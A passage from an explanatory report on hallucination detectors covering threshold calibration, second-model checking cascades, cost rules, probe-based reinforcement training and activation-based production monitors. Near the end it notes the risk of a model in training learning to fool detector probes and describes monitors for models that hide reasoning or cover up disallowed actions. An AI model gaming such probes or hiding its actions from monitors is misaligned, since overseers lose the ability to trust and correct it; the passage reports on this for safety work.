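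Suppose the company labels 200 answers and finds 190 correct and 10 hallucinated. The true false-alarm rate is probably between 6% and 14%, which is precise enough for many purposes. The share of hallucinations caught is much less certain. If the detector catches 8 of the 10, the estimate is 80% with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Labelling more answers at random improves this estimate slowly, because only one in 20 is hallucinated. The company can instead label extra answers from the high-scoring group, as long as it corrects for sampling that group more heavily.

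Xue and colleagues tested how well cut-offs carry over to new questions. They set the cut-offs on 400 labelled questions and tested them on 400 others from the same dataset. Performance was close to that of cut-offs set on the test questions themselves, with fresh samples of the answers. They did not test a change of dataset, which is where SAPLMA's cut-off failed. Their theoretical guarantee depends on whichever group of answers is smaller, which in practice is usually the hallucinated ones.

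Traffic changes over time, so a detector's cut-off needs checking with new labels. A sudden change in the share of answers the detector flags can be an early sign of such a shift, and counting flags requires no labels.

### Sending doubtful answers to a second check

A company can use a second model to check answers when the first score is inconclusive. Xue and colleagues set two cut-offs on the mean pairwise distance. The system passes answers below the lower one, flags answers above the upper one, and sends the rest to a second model. That model answers the same question ten times, and the system measures how far its answers disagree with the first model's.

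In the Scottish example, the distance was 0.58, which is between cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.7, so the question would go to the second model. If all ten of that model's answers were "William Wallace", they would match four of the first model's ten answers, and the distance between the two sets would be 0.6. With a final cut-off of 0.5, the detector would flag the answer.

Across 20 pairs of models, adding a second model always improved on agreement within one model. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the largest gain in AUROC averaged 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the dataset. The savings from sending only doubtful cases were more modest:

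| Share of the gain kept | Share of questions sent to the second model |
|---|---|
| 70% | 40–49% |
| 80% | 52–63% |
| 95% | 72–87% |

If the second model is ten times as large as the first, sending it every question adds ten times the original computation, and sending it 40% of them still adds four times. A weaker second model can also help, but it works best when used on only some of the questions.

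This arrangement misses errors that the first model repeats ten times. Their distance is near 0, so they never reach the second model, which is one of the few things that could catch them. Sending it a small random share of the confident answers as well would at least show how often this happens.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on its price and on the harm it prevents. If the detector's score is a reliable probability, the rule is to check an answer when

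probability of hallucination × chance that the check catches it × cost of the error > cost of the check

For example, if a check costs 2 cents and catches every error, and a missed error costs the company a dollar, it should check any answer with more than a 2% chance of being wrong. If the check catches only half the errors, the threshold rises to 4%. This rule needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 30% of the answers with a score of 0.3 are hallucinated. A high AUROC does not guarantee calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

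A second model is useful for questions where the two models are likely to make different mistakes. A search is better for recent events and obscure facts, which both models may have missed in training, or when the user needs a source. The search result then needs an entailment check, which has the limits described earlier.

### Detectors in training and in production

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes to train Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, to hallucinate less. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web to label factual claims in Gemma's long answers, and the researchers trained two probes on these labels. One finds the claims as Gemma writes, and the other estimates whether each claim is hallucinated.

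When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes grade the retractions and corrections, and these grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The probes depend on ground truth only through past labels, so none of them needs a reference answer to score a new claim.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The trained model making fewer errors by itself accounted for 10 percentage points of this, and repairing individual claims accounted for 13. The other 35 points came from inserting corrections into the text while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Much of that effect doesn't depend on the new training. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's plain-language account of the project, reports that corrections in the text already gave the original model a 24.9% reduction.

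The project also shows that validation results can differ from performance in use. The probe that judges claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. When it ran on the trained model, with the other probe choosing the claims, it caught 56% of hallucinations at a cut-off of 0.7, and 85% of its flags were right. Gemma correctly fixed 22% of the caught hallucinations and retracted 36%, but mishandled the other 42%. The system therefore caught and properly handled fewer than a third of all hallucinations. Gemini supplied the training labels and also graded the final results, so some of its mistakes may count in the system's favor, although the researchers checked labels by hand.

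Cost is the strongest argument for the probes. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000. They suggest that future systems could use the expensive checker only when the probe's result is uncertain.

Training against a detector also risks teaching the model to fool it. Goodfire ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not earn rewards by altering the activations the probes read. After training, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the original. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might change this.

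Companies already use models' internal activity to monitor them in production, though mainly for purposes other than catching factual mistakes. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand networks completely to work with more immediate uses in safety. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more. Some of Anthropic's production monitors now use tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the primary line of defense. Lindsey focuses on misaligned behavior, such as attempts to cover up disallowed actions, and gives no error rates for detecting factual mistakes.
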